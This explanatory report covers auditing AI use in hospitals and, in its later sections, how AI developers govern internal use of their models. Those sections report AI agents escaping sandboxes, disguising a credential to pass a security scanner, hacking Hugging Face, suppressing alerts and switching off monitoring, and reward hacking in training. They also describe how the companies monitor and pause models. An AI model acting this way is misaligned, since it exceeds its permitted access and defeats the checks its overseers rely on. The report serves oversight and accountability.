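Doctors in practice sessions know that the drafts contain errors, so they check more carefully than they would at the end of a working week, and repeating the sessions won't change this. Airport security services deal with the same problem by inserting images of fake weapons into real baggage scans. A hospital can't put false statements into real patients' summaries, so it has to check samples of doctors' ordinary work instead.

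The results should go to the review team as well as to the doctors. If most doctors on the ward still miss the deleted blood thinner after three sessions, more training is unlikely to solve the problem. The hospital could use software to compare the medicines in the record with those in the draft. If that doesn't work either, it should take discharge summaries off the approved list.

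## Auditing use and reporting back to users

A practice session shows how many errors a doctor can catch when she knows they are there. To learn what she catches in an ordinary week, the hospital has to check a sample of real summaries against the patients' records. It then has to tell her what it found.

An intensive care unit in Guangxi, China, audits its use of antimicrobial drugs every day and reports back to the medical team. *Practice model of unit-based clinical pharmacists’ individualized daily antimicrobial use density monitoring* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine. By 17:00 the pharmacist has entered every patient in the 12-bed unit on a spreadsheet, with diagnoses, liver and kidney results, current drugs and total dose. The pharmacist highlights anyone on three or more antimicrobials, or on at least 2.5 standard daily doses in total, and notes any change worth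 making. The sheet goes to the team's group chat. On the next morning's round, the pharmacist discusses each highlighted patient with the doctor and nurse and records what they decide.

Preparing the sheet takes 30 to 60 minutes a day. Doctors accepted 91.7% of the recommendations, and antimicrobial consumption fell by 11.9%. Huang and colleagues' study had no comparison unit, and the same pharmacist did the work throughout, so another hospital might not get the same result. The acceptance rate measures only doctors' trust in the advice, which could still have been wrong. But the routine is a good model for an AI audit because it combines a record of use, a rule for choosing cases, a qualified reviewer and a quick way to report back to the prescriber.

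### Faults in the model and faults in its use

A prescription records a doctor's decision, but a signed discharge summary doesn't show which parts the model wrote and which the doctor checked. Suppose a patient should restart a blood thinner in a week, and a model drafts the summary:

| The draft | What the doctor did | Model's performance | Doctor's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the advice | Added it before signing | Faulty | Good |
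| Omits the advice | Signed without noticing | Faulty | Unsafe |
| Includes the advice | Deleted it to shorten the letter | Sound | Unsafe |
| Includes the advice | Signed without reading | Sound | Unsafe, though harmless this time |

An auditor who saw only the signed letters would find two good ones and two bad ones. She couldn't tell that the model had left something out of one bad letter and the doctor had deleted something from the other, or that nobody had read one of the good letters.

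The cause of an error determines who needs to hear about it. The review team needs to know how often the model omits information, because the team may have to change the instructions, complain to the supplier or stop using the model for this task. If a doctor signs letters without reading them, a colleague should raise this with the doctor. If the search step misses specialists' notes, training doctors won't fix it.

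The auditor should also look at discharges where the doctor wrote the summary without the model. These don't appear in the model's log, so she has to start from the hospital's list of all discharges. Without these cases, she can't tell whether doctors are avoiding the model needlessly, or whether its drafts leave out more than summaries written by doctors do.

### What the log has to hold

For each summary, the log should hold the prompt, the system instructions, the documents the software retrieved, the model version, the draft, the signed text, the user and the times. Comparing the draft with the signed text shows what the doctor changed.

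Logs for an agent need more detail, because its final message may not show which files it opened. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a logging platform that stores each job as a tree of steps, such as a document search or a call to another program, with the time each one took. The platform also adds a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a record's contents. If someone later changes the record, the code no longer matches. Naik and colleagues work for an AI company and are promoting the platform, but they make a fair distinction between recording what a system does and controlling it, since even a perfect log wouldn't stop an agent from emailing a confidential file.

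An organisation that kept only the fingerprints of its documents, to protect privacy, could prove that a document was genuine but couldn't check whether its contents were right.

Logs do not record whether a doctor was paying attention, but the hospital can use indirect signs, such as whether she opened the medicines list before signing or how long she had the draft on screen. A doctor who has looked after the patient all week may need very little time, so a short interval is a reason to review the case but does not prove she was inattentive. The purpose of a request is also hard to determine, since many prompts do not include it. The software could make users pick a task from a menu, but people in a hurry will pick the first option.

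### How many records to read

Suppose a share *p* of all summaries has a serious fault, and a reviewer reads *n* of them, chosen at random. The probability that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so her chance of seeing at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% are faulty and she reads 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If she reads 30, it is 26%.

| Share of records with a fault | Records needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time at 15 minutes each |
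|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 hours |

A reviewer who checks 300 records and finds no faults can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the records are faulty. That may not be good enough, because a hospital that produces 15,000 summaries a year with a fault rate of 0.5% sends out 75 faulty ones.

The formula also assumes that she notices every fault in the records she reads. If she notices 70% of them, reading 300 records gives her an 88% chance, and she would need to read 427 for 95%. She is most likely to miss omissions, for the same reason the doctor missed them.

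Small samples are even less reliable for comparing teams. If one ward has two faults in 300 records and another has five in 300, chance could easily explain the difference.

Drug programmes are also short of reviewers. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Efficiency of Antimicrobial Stewardship Reviews Using Artificial Intelligence Modelling* that the antimicrobial stewardship team at Singapore General Hospital has to review ten cases to find two inappropriate ones, and has enough staff to audit only about 30% of the antibiotics prescribed.

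A hospital can learn more from the same hours of review by splitting the sample. Of 300 records, it might choose 200 at random from all discharges and 100 from patients whose blood thinners or insulin changed during the stay, where an omission would do the most damage. It would need to report the two parts separately, because the fault rate in the second group can't be used to estimate the rate across the hospital.

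### Who judges, and by what standard

The reviewer should know the work, so discharge summaries should be reviewed by a doctor or pharmacist. She shouldn't manage the people she reviews, and she can judge more fairly if the software hides who signed each summary and whether a model drafted it.

The ward would do better to ask three narrow questions than to ask "Is this a good summary?", which is too vague. Does the letter list every medicine the ward started or stopped? Does it mention each test result still to come? Does it state anything the record doesn't support? Two reviewers can answer these separately for the same 30 letters and then compare their answers. If they often disagree, the hospital should revise the questions before it scores anyone.

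Narrow questions also speed up auditing. Patel, Saiman and colleagues wanted to give immediate feedback to staff in a neonatal intensive care unit, but couldn't because judging whether an antibiotic was appropriate meant collecting and analysing so much data (*Development of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Intervention Using a Model of Actionable Feedback*, 2012).

### Whether feedback changes behaviour

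The largest body of evidence is in Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback*, which Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues published in 2025. It includes 292 randomised trials up to June 2020, mostly of doctors and often of prescribing. On average, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals did what they were supposed to by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), an estimate Cochrane rates as moderate certainty. The median improvement was 2.7 points, and a quarter of the outcomes did not improve. The average is probably higher than the median partly because a few programmes did much better than the typical one, although the two figures also weight the trials differently.

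Most of the trials combined feedback with something else, usually education, and programmes with more of these additions had larger effects. So did programmes where performance was poor to begin with. The reviewers also looked for features that the more successful programmes shared:

- Each person saw figures for her own work, not her team's.
- The figures compared her with the best performers or a target. A comparison with the average of all colleagues showed no significant benefit.
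- A respected colleague whom she already knew took part.
- The feedback involved discussion as well as something in writing.
- It came with a specific plan for improvement.

These comparisons are between trials that differed in many other ways, so they suggest what good design looks like but don't prove it. One result has already reversed. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* summarises an earlier edition, which covered 140 trials and linked repeated feedback to larger effects. The new edition links it to smaller ones. Organisations may repeat feedback mainly when a problem is stubborn, so the new result doesn't show that one report is better than four.

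In a trial published in 2016, Meeker and colleagues tested three ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing for colds, bronchitis and other infections that antibiotics don't help. The trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. One method showed clinicians suggested alternatives on screen, another required them to write a justification for each unnecessary antibiotic, and the third sent them a monthly email comparing them with the clinicians who had the lowest rates of unnecessary prescribing. Practices used any combination of the three, or none, for 18 months. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* (2017), a US government summary, reports that the written justifications and the peer comparison lowered prescribing relative to the control practices.

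The extra fall was 7.0 percentage points for justifications and 5.2 for peer comparison, according to AAFP, the American association of family doctors. The control group's rate fell by 11 points, more than either method added. AAFP attributes this to clinicians knowing they were being watched. The education every group received could also explain some of it, as could a general decline in such prescribing.

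The researchers then stopped the interventions and followed the clinicians for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Group | When the interventions ended | After the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
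| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Only the peer comparison group was still significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggest that clinicians in this group may have come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were, whereas those who had to write justifications would have noticed at once when the justification box disappeared. All the clinicians were volunteers, and even the peer comparison group had begun to slip, so the researchers recommend keeping such measures in place long term.

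Peer comparison doesn't always work. EBSCO's *Audits and Feedback to Improve Antibiotic Stewardship* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 3,426 primary care doctors with medium or high prescribing rates to quarterly feedback or no feedback. The feedback had not reduced prescribing after two years, according to AMR Insights' *Effect of Antibiotic Prescription Audit and Feedback on Antibiotic Prescribing* (2023). But in Ontario, a single posted letter lowered antibiotic prescribing by about 5%. epocrates' *Simple mailed feedback delivers big returns for antibiotic stewardship* (2026) puts the letter's cost at 5.50 Canadian dollars per doctor and the savings at 43.03. The letter was cheap partly because the province already had the prescribing data, and an AI audit costs far more if somebody has to read the cases.

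In San Diego County, the medical examiner gave clinicians feedback about a single event by writing to those whose patient had died of an overdose. In the original trial, published in 2018 and covering 826 clinicians and 167 deaths, the letters reduced the quantity of opioids dispensed by 9.7% over three months. Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, followed the same clinicians for longer. Between four and 12 months after the letter, the reduction was 7.1% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 13.8%). The number of high-dose prescriptions did not fall in that period.

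The letter accounted for only a small part of the change. Clinicians who received it went from about 328 to 132 milligrams of opioids a week, measured in morphine equivalents, while those who didn't went from 329 to 142. Still, a 7% difference is a good result for one letter.

A hospital could do something similar. If a patient has a stroke after a summary left out the advice on her blood thinner, the hospital should tell the doctor who signed the summary, since the doctor may otherwise never find out. But the hospital can't rely on disasters for feedback, and a doctor who has just had such news may stop using the model even for work it does well.

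### Giving the ward its results

AI audits often lack the clear goal that the trials had. Antibiotics don't cure colds, so everyone could agree that a lower prescribing rate was better. People don't agree on how often a doctor should use a language model, and an email praising the lightest users would encourage doctors to avoid it needlessly. The hospital should compare doctors on something plainly bad, such as signing a summary without opening the medicines list.

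Individual figures also need more data than a sample usually provides. Suppose 30 doctors each wrote ten of the 300 audited summaries with AI help, and each had a 10% chance of missing an error in any summary. By luck, about ten doctors would have a perfect score and about eight would have two or more errors, so an email ranking them would praise some and embarrass others at random.

The ward can avoid this by using the log to rank doctors and the sample to find examples. Software can check whether the doctor opened the medicines list for every summary, which gives hundreds of observations per doctor each year. A senior colleague then shows each doctor how her rate of opening the list compares with that of the best quarter of the ward, and goes through one or two letters in which she missed something. They agree on one change, such as checking the medicines before reading the rest of the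 draft. Three months later, the colleague checks her rate again.

The review team looks for faults that many doctors missed. If the software's omissions are concentrated among patients with long records, the team can change the search step and rerun its saved test cases. If the omission rate doesn't fall, the team has grounds to restrict the software's use.

Staff may object to figures broken down by person. The neonatal clinicians in Patel and colleagues' study strongly resisted assigning responsibility to individuals. Their objection is reasonable on a ward where several people decide each treatment, but it is weaker for a discharge summary, which one person signs.

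### A benchmark for antibiotics

Hospitals can compare their antibiotic use with a national prediction using the Standardized Antimicrobial Administration Ratio (SAAR), which divides observed days of therapy by predicted days. A patient who receives one drug on one day adds one day of therapy, whatever the dose. In an example from CDC, a hospital's adult wards recorded 94 days of therapy with a group of drugs for resistant infections in one quarter, against 53.763 predicted. The ratio was 1.748, or about 75% more use than predicted.

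CDC bases the prediction on data from other hospitals, fitting a statistical model for each drug category that relates use in a baseline year to ward type and hospital features. CDC's *2024 National Healthcare Safety Network Antimicrobial Use Option Report* (2026) is the first to use 2023 as the baseline, and covers 3,288 hospitals with 18,824 adult wards and units. In that report, the ratio of actual to predicted use for one group of antifungal drugs ranged from 0.682 in orthopaedic trauma wards to 1.171 in burn wards.

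A ratio of 1.0 means a ward used the same amount of antimicrobials as similar wards did in 2023. If those wards all prescribed too much, this ward did too. CDC's *Keys to Success with the SAAR* therefore warns that the ratio does not definitively measure whether use was appropriate, and that any value may deserve investigation.

AI use has no such ratio, because it has no unit like a day of therapy and no national body collects comparable records from thousands of employers. Even with those records, nobody could make a sensible prediction yet. Burn wards need antifungals because burns get infected, but nobody knows how much a personnel office with 12 staff should use a language model. A baseline from 2023 would reflect the use of models that couldn't do much of the work staff now give to AI.

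An organisation can still keep counts for a defined task and compare them with its own earlier figures. For discharge summaries, it might track serious omissions per 100 summaries, the share of summaries that doctors signed without looking at the medicines list, and the share of all discharges for which doctors used the model.

An organisation auditing its AI use should expect the quality and quantity of that use to change independently. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* reports that in a ten-hospital trial of reviewing antibiotics at discharge, overall prescribing did not fall, but researchers who read the charts found a significant rise in prescribing quality. A hospital that had only counted prescriptions would have concluded that the reviews had failed.

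### Monitoring an ability across many uses

Auditing each task separately can miss a weakness that several tasks share. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which pools the results from all the tasks that rely on the same ability of one model, such as summarising, extracting information, classifying, answering questions or translating.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to write discharge summaries, notes of recorded consultations and instructions for patients. The model occasionally omits information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Reviewers read 200 records from each task and find three, two and four omissions. If they pool the 600 records and sort them by input length, they might find that eight of the nine omissions come from the 80 longest. The hospital would then know to shorten the input before it reaches the model, which would improve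 all three tasks.

Kellogg and colleagues recommend two levels of checking. Automated measures and a second language model, acting as a judge, cheaply screen a large number of outputs, and people review the flagged ones. A central team runs the monitoring, because each department alone would see only its own few faults. Someone also has to be responsible for finding the cause of the faults.

The proposal is untested, and its example is hypothetical. Pooling can hide a problem as well as reveal one. If the model handles consultation notes well but fails on discharge summaries, a large number of good notes will make the combined rate look fine. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring, and that many of the measures have no validated automatic version yet.

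Hospitals that share a model could pool their findings without sharing patients' data, but only if they log use the same way. Kellogg and colleagues point to MedLog, a proposed standard for recording each clinical use of AI, as a start.

### Letting software choose the cases

Software can save reviewers time by picking out the cases most likely to need review. *Real-world Antimicrobial Stewardship Experience in a Large Academic Medical Center* (2022) describes an attempt in Maryland to identify antibiotic orders that reviewers could safely skip. A machine learning model cut reviews by 49% while keeping 78% of the orders on which the team had given feedback. A simpler model, which used only the class of drug and the reason for prescribing it, cut reviews by a third and kept 81%.

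If 200 of every 1,000 orders needed feedback, the first model would leave the team 510 to review. The team would find 156 of the 200 and miss the other 44. Nearly a third of its reviews would lead to feedback, instead of a fifth, and it could use the time saved to audit antibiotics it had never had time for. Whether that is worth missing 44 orders depends on how serious they are.

A model trained on reviewers' past decisions will tend to skip whatever those reviewers used to overlook. A hospital that adopted such a model to choose which records of AI use to review should keep reading a small random sample of the records it skips.

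### Letting software judge them

Judging a case is harder. At Stanford, Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, had two AI agents assess 67 orders for blood cultures, tests that look for bacteria in the blood. One agent read the patient's notes against the hospital's criteria and the other checked its answer. An infection specialist had already judged the same orders:

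| Specialist's judgement | Orders | Agents reached the same judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 31 | 24 (77.4%) |
| Inappropriate | 36 | 13 (36.1%) |

The study's headline sensitivity of 77.4% is the share of appropriate orders that the agents correctly identified. An auditor wants to find the inappropriate orders, and the agents passed 23 of the 36.

The wording of the prompts had a large effect on the agents' answers. When the prompt stated that the task was to judge whether an order was appropriate, the first agent consistently agreed with the doctors who had placed it. The second agent overturned nearly every answer when its prompt included a warning that the first might be wrong. The results in the table come from a more neutral wording, about whether the patient met certain criteria for an unnamed test. Even then, the agents tended to favour the care team's decision, and the word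 "sepsis" in the notes seemed to influence their answers.

The scoring rule caused some of the failure. An order passed if a single note seemed to meet the criteria, and one patient had nearly 500 notes. Requiring more than half of the notes to agree raised the share of inappropriate orders caught to 97%, but the agents then passed none of the appropriate ones.

The study was small, came from one hospital and used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, that are far weaker than current ones. A stronger model might do much better, but the study is still a good reason to test a judge model on the organisation's own records before relying on it. The ward can use its practice drafts for this, because the trainer knows which ones have had a blood thinner deleted. If the judge model catches only a third of the planted errors, then a report from it that lists no errors is very weak evidence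 that the records have none.

### Staff privacy and the risks of a log

If a log is detailed enough for an audit, the employer can also see from it what staff don't know, which may drive some of them back to chatbots on their phones. The feedback trials don't show how many would switch because of logging. Knowing they were being watched seems to have improved doctors' prescribing in Meeker and colleagues' control group, but doctors can stop using an approved model to avoid being watched, whereas they can't stop prescribing.

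The organisation can limit who sees which parts of the log. On a hospital ward, for example, reviewers read records without names, and one person outside the ward holds the key that links the records to users. Each doctor sees her own results, while her manager sees only those for the ward as a whole. The policy should say in advance when the employer may use the log for discipline, and limit this to serious matters such as deliberately copying patients' data. If managers search the log even once to find out who is slow at writing letters, staff will not trust it again.

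The log also puts the organisation at risk. It gathers confidential material from many systems in one place, which makes it attractive to thieves. In a lawsuit, a patient's lawyer may be able to obtain it, along with audit reports showing that the hospital knew about the omissions and did nothing.

A hospital that kept no log would avoid this, but if it discovered a fault, it could not find the other patients affected. A reasonable compromise is to delete most prompts and drafts after a fixed period, keep the audited cases longer, and keep the totals indefinitely. The period has to be long enough for complaints to arrive, and the hospital must suspend deletion once it expects a legal case.

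### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act will settle part of this for organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who qualifies for public benefits. It would not normally cover an assistant that only helps staff draft letters.

| Subject | What Article 26 requires |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Monitor the system as its instructions describe. If it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Report serious incidents. |
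| Logs | Keep the logs that the system generates automatically, where the organisation controls them, for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. |
| Workers | Before using such a system at work, tell the workers it will affect and their representatives. |

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An employer that deletes logs after 90 days therefore has time to change its settings, but should ask suppliers now whether it will control the logs. Naik and colleagues connect this duty with Articles 12 and 19, which require that high-risk systems can record events and that their providers keep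 the logs.

The Act's duty to inform workers applies when an employer uses a high-risk system on them. It doesn't apply merely because an auditor reads a clerk's prompts to an ordinary chatbot, though data protection and employment law may require the employer to tell the clerk and justify the monitoring. However, the Act classes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. If a hospital used a language model to score how carefully each doctor checks AI-written drafts, that auditing tool could itself be high-risk, even if the drafting tool was not.

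## How AI developers govern their own internal use

Internal deployment is an AI developer's use of its own models in its own work. A developer can audit its own use of a model more closely than any customer can, because it holds the logs, the training data and the model itself. It also has more to check, because its engineers use new models before anyone outside has reviewed them, as well as some models that customers never get. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that it has no plans to release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

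Agents now do much of this work. Anthropic has reported that about 30,000 agents run at a time on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. If each took one action a minute (a rate assumed for illustration), they would take 43.2 million actions a day. A person reading one action every ten seconds for eight hours a day would get through 2,880, so the company would need 15,000 people to read them all. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August.

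At an AI developer, the people who approve internal uses of a model also gain from them. Refusing a use could delay a release, and a model that speeds up research helps the company build its next one before a competitor does. A hospital's review team may also face pressure from a manager who is enthusiastic about a model, but the hospital doesn't sell the model.

A developer also decides which safeguards apply to its own staff and contractors, whereas a customer usually gets the supplier's safeguards automatically. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in contractor safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report.

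A developer can repair a faulty model itself, whereas a customer such as a hospital can only report the fault to its supplier. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun reward hacking, or finding ways to earn the training reward without doing the task. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy and discarded three days of training.

### What the developers say they do

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's policy on the most serious risks. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This resembles Stanford's arrangement, in which an ethics lab advises and executives decide. A model that reaches the framework's "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does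 not plan to release it.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox. Once staff begin to use it, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developer intends. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the policy, explains that containment loosens at this stage because employees can give the model access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, whereas training environments no longer have a live internet connection.

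One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is to prevent dangerous use of the company's models "within Anthropic itself". The practical details come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. Google DeepMind's column below is based on the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out policy but doesn't describe daily operations.

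| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before internal use | August post gives no approval procedure | Advisory group, leadership and board committee; safeguards during development at the Critical level | A documented safety argument before large-scale internal use, once a model could greatly speed up AI research |
| Limits on staff and systems | Fewer people and programs with standing access to model files; outgoing traffic blocked by default | Isolated environments; strictest rules for models with strong cyber abilities | Tighter security for model files as abilities grow |
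| Monitoring | Most internal use of agents, with real-time blocking in high-risk tests and training | Frontier training runs and tests, and internal use of its coding agent | Automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning, as an early measure |
| Reporting | Risk reports every three to six months | Published accounts of some incidents | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
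| Power to stop | Software can end a task and alert a person; who can order a wider pause is undisclosed | Safety, security and research teams | Who can halt a run is undisclosed |

OpenAI gives the most detail about stopping a model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's most serious alerts go to all three teams in the table. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. By November, OpenAI could also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, using a central system that it describes in *Control Room*. If that system fails, the models stop. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

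In its posts, neither company says how many staff may use an unreleased model or mentions any request that reviewers refused, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

### A model that kept trying

The first of three cases from 2026 comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and the model began to misbehave in ways that earlier tests had missed. On one job, it had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the benchmark it was working on required results to be posted on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. On another job, it disguised a login credential to get it past a security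 scanner.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

These incidents led OpenAI to pause all internal deployment of the model. It hasn't disclosed who made the decision or how long the pause lasted. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long jobs. It also added monitoring that covers a whole job, because a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to something nobody would approve. If the monitor pauses a job, the user reviews it and can let it continue. This is convenient, but the user has an interest in letting the job finish. For high-risk work, an organisation copying this design should send the alert to someone else.

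OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. An independent reviewer might have rated it as more severe.

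OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks since access had resumed. The next day it announced that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and didn't monitor every test in which a model could use tools.

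### The halt to work on Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model it was testing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in all internal Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and more monitoring.

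Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold. Such a commitment is useful because nobody has to argue from scratch for a costly delay as a release date approaches. OpenAI hasn't named the people who ordered the halt. Under the framework, its leadership would normally make that decision with advice from the advisory group.

The halt overlapped with wider pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack. Several of these affected reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) brings the account up to 1 September:

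| Work | Restriction | What restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra work below the new security standard | Paused from 7 August | Moving each piece of work to an environment that met the standard, with safety research first |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned training run | On hold until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
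| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Not yet restored |

By then, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI also judged the safeguards good enough to release the model with limits on advanced cyber work. OpenAI itself had set the standard, tested the model against it and decided that the model had passed.

The new isolation failed within weeks, when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the internet on 20 September. Detection had improved since July. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

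OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with the new monitoring and got an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. But replaying a known attack is an easy test, because the designers already know what to look for. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

### Anthropic's pauses and reassignments

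OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was connected to it by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its tests, in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

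Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, internal tests. It also paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. Anthropic doesn't say who ordered these pauses.

Anthropic resumed internal tests after moving the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and adding software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. External tests resumed under agreed practices. Testers should now confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, check that the task can be solved, and state in the prompt what the model may not touch. By 31 August most of the training had restarted, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring software.

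The same post describes a large reassignment of staff that began in early April, when Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers moved to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer, before Anthropic knew about the incidents.

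Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of them and reinstated the faulty ones only after they were repaired. Some had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The bank's reviewer with 200 requests to clear would be prone to the same mistake.

This was a serious effort, but Anthropic accepts that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has added tests for the behaviour.

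OpenAI detected the long-running model's behaviour through its own monitoring, but the company took a week to learn of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found its incidents only after a competitor had announced a similar one. Both companies acted firmly once they knew of a problem, so their internal governance in 2026 was weaker at detecting problems than at responding to them.

### What the law requires

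California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. The law also protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously.

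Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer counts if the model evades controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers therefore might not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone.

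The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious incidents. However, a recital to the Act excludes a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model used only in the company's research department might therefore be exempt.

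OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets both sets of rules, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator can compare these public promises with each company's conduct. OpenAI's framework explains that the older Preparedness Framework goes beyond current legal requirements in places, so parts of the company's internal procedure remain voluntary.

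California is also relying on laws other than SB 53. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its testing. He counts 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from risky practices. No court has ruled on the allegations. If he wins, a court could supervise how a developer tests its models before release, which SB 53 leaves largely to the developer.

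### The White House accord and embedded assessors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This resembles how companies govern their accounts, where managers keep controls, an outside firm tests them and directors receive the results. However, AI auditors have little comparable to the accounting standards that financial auditors apply.

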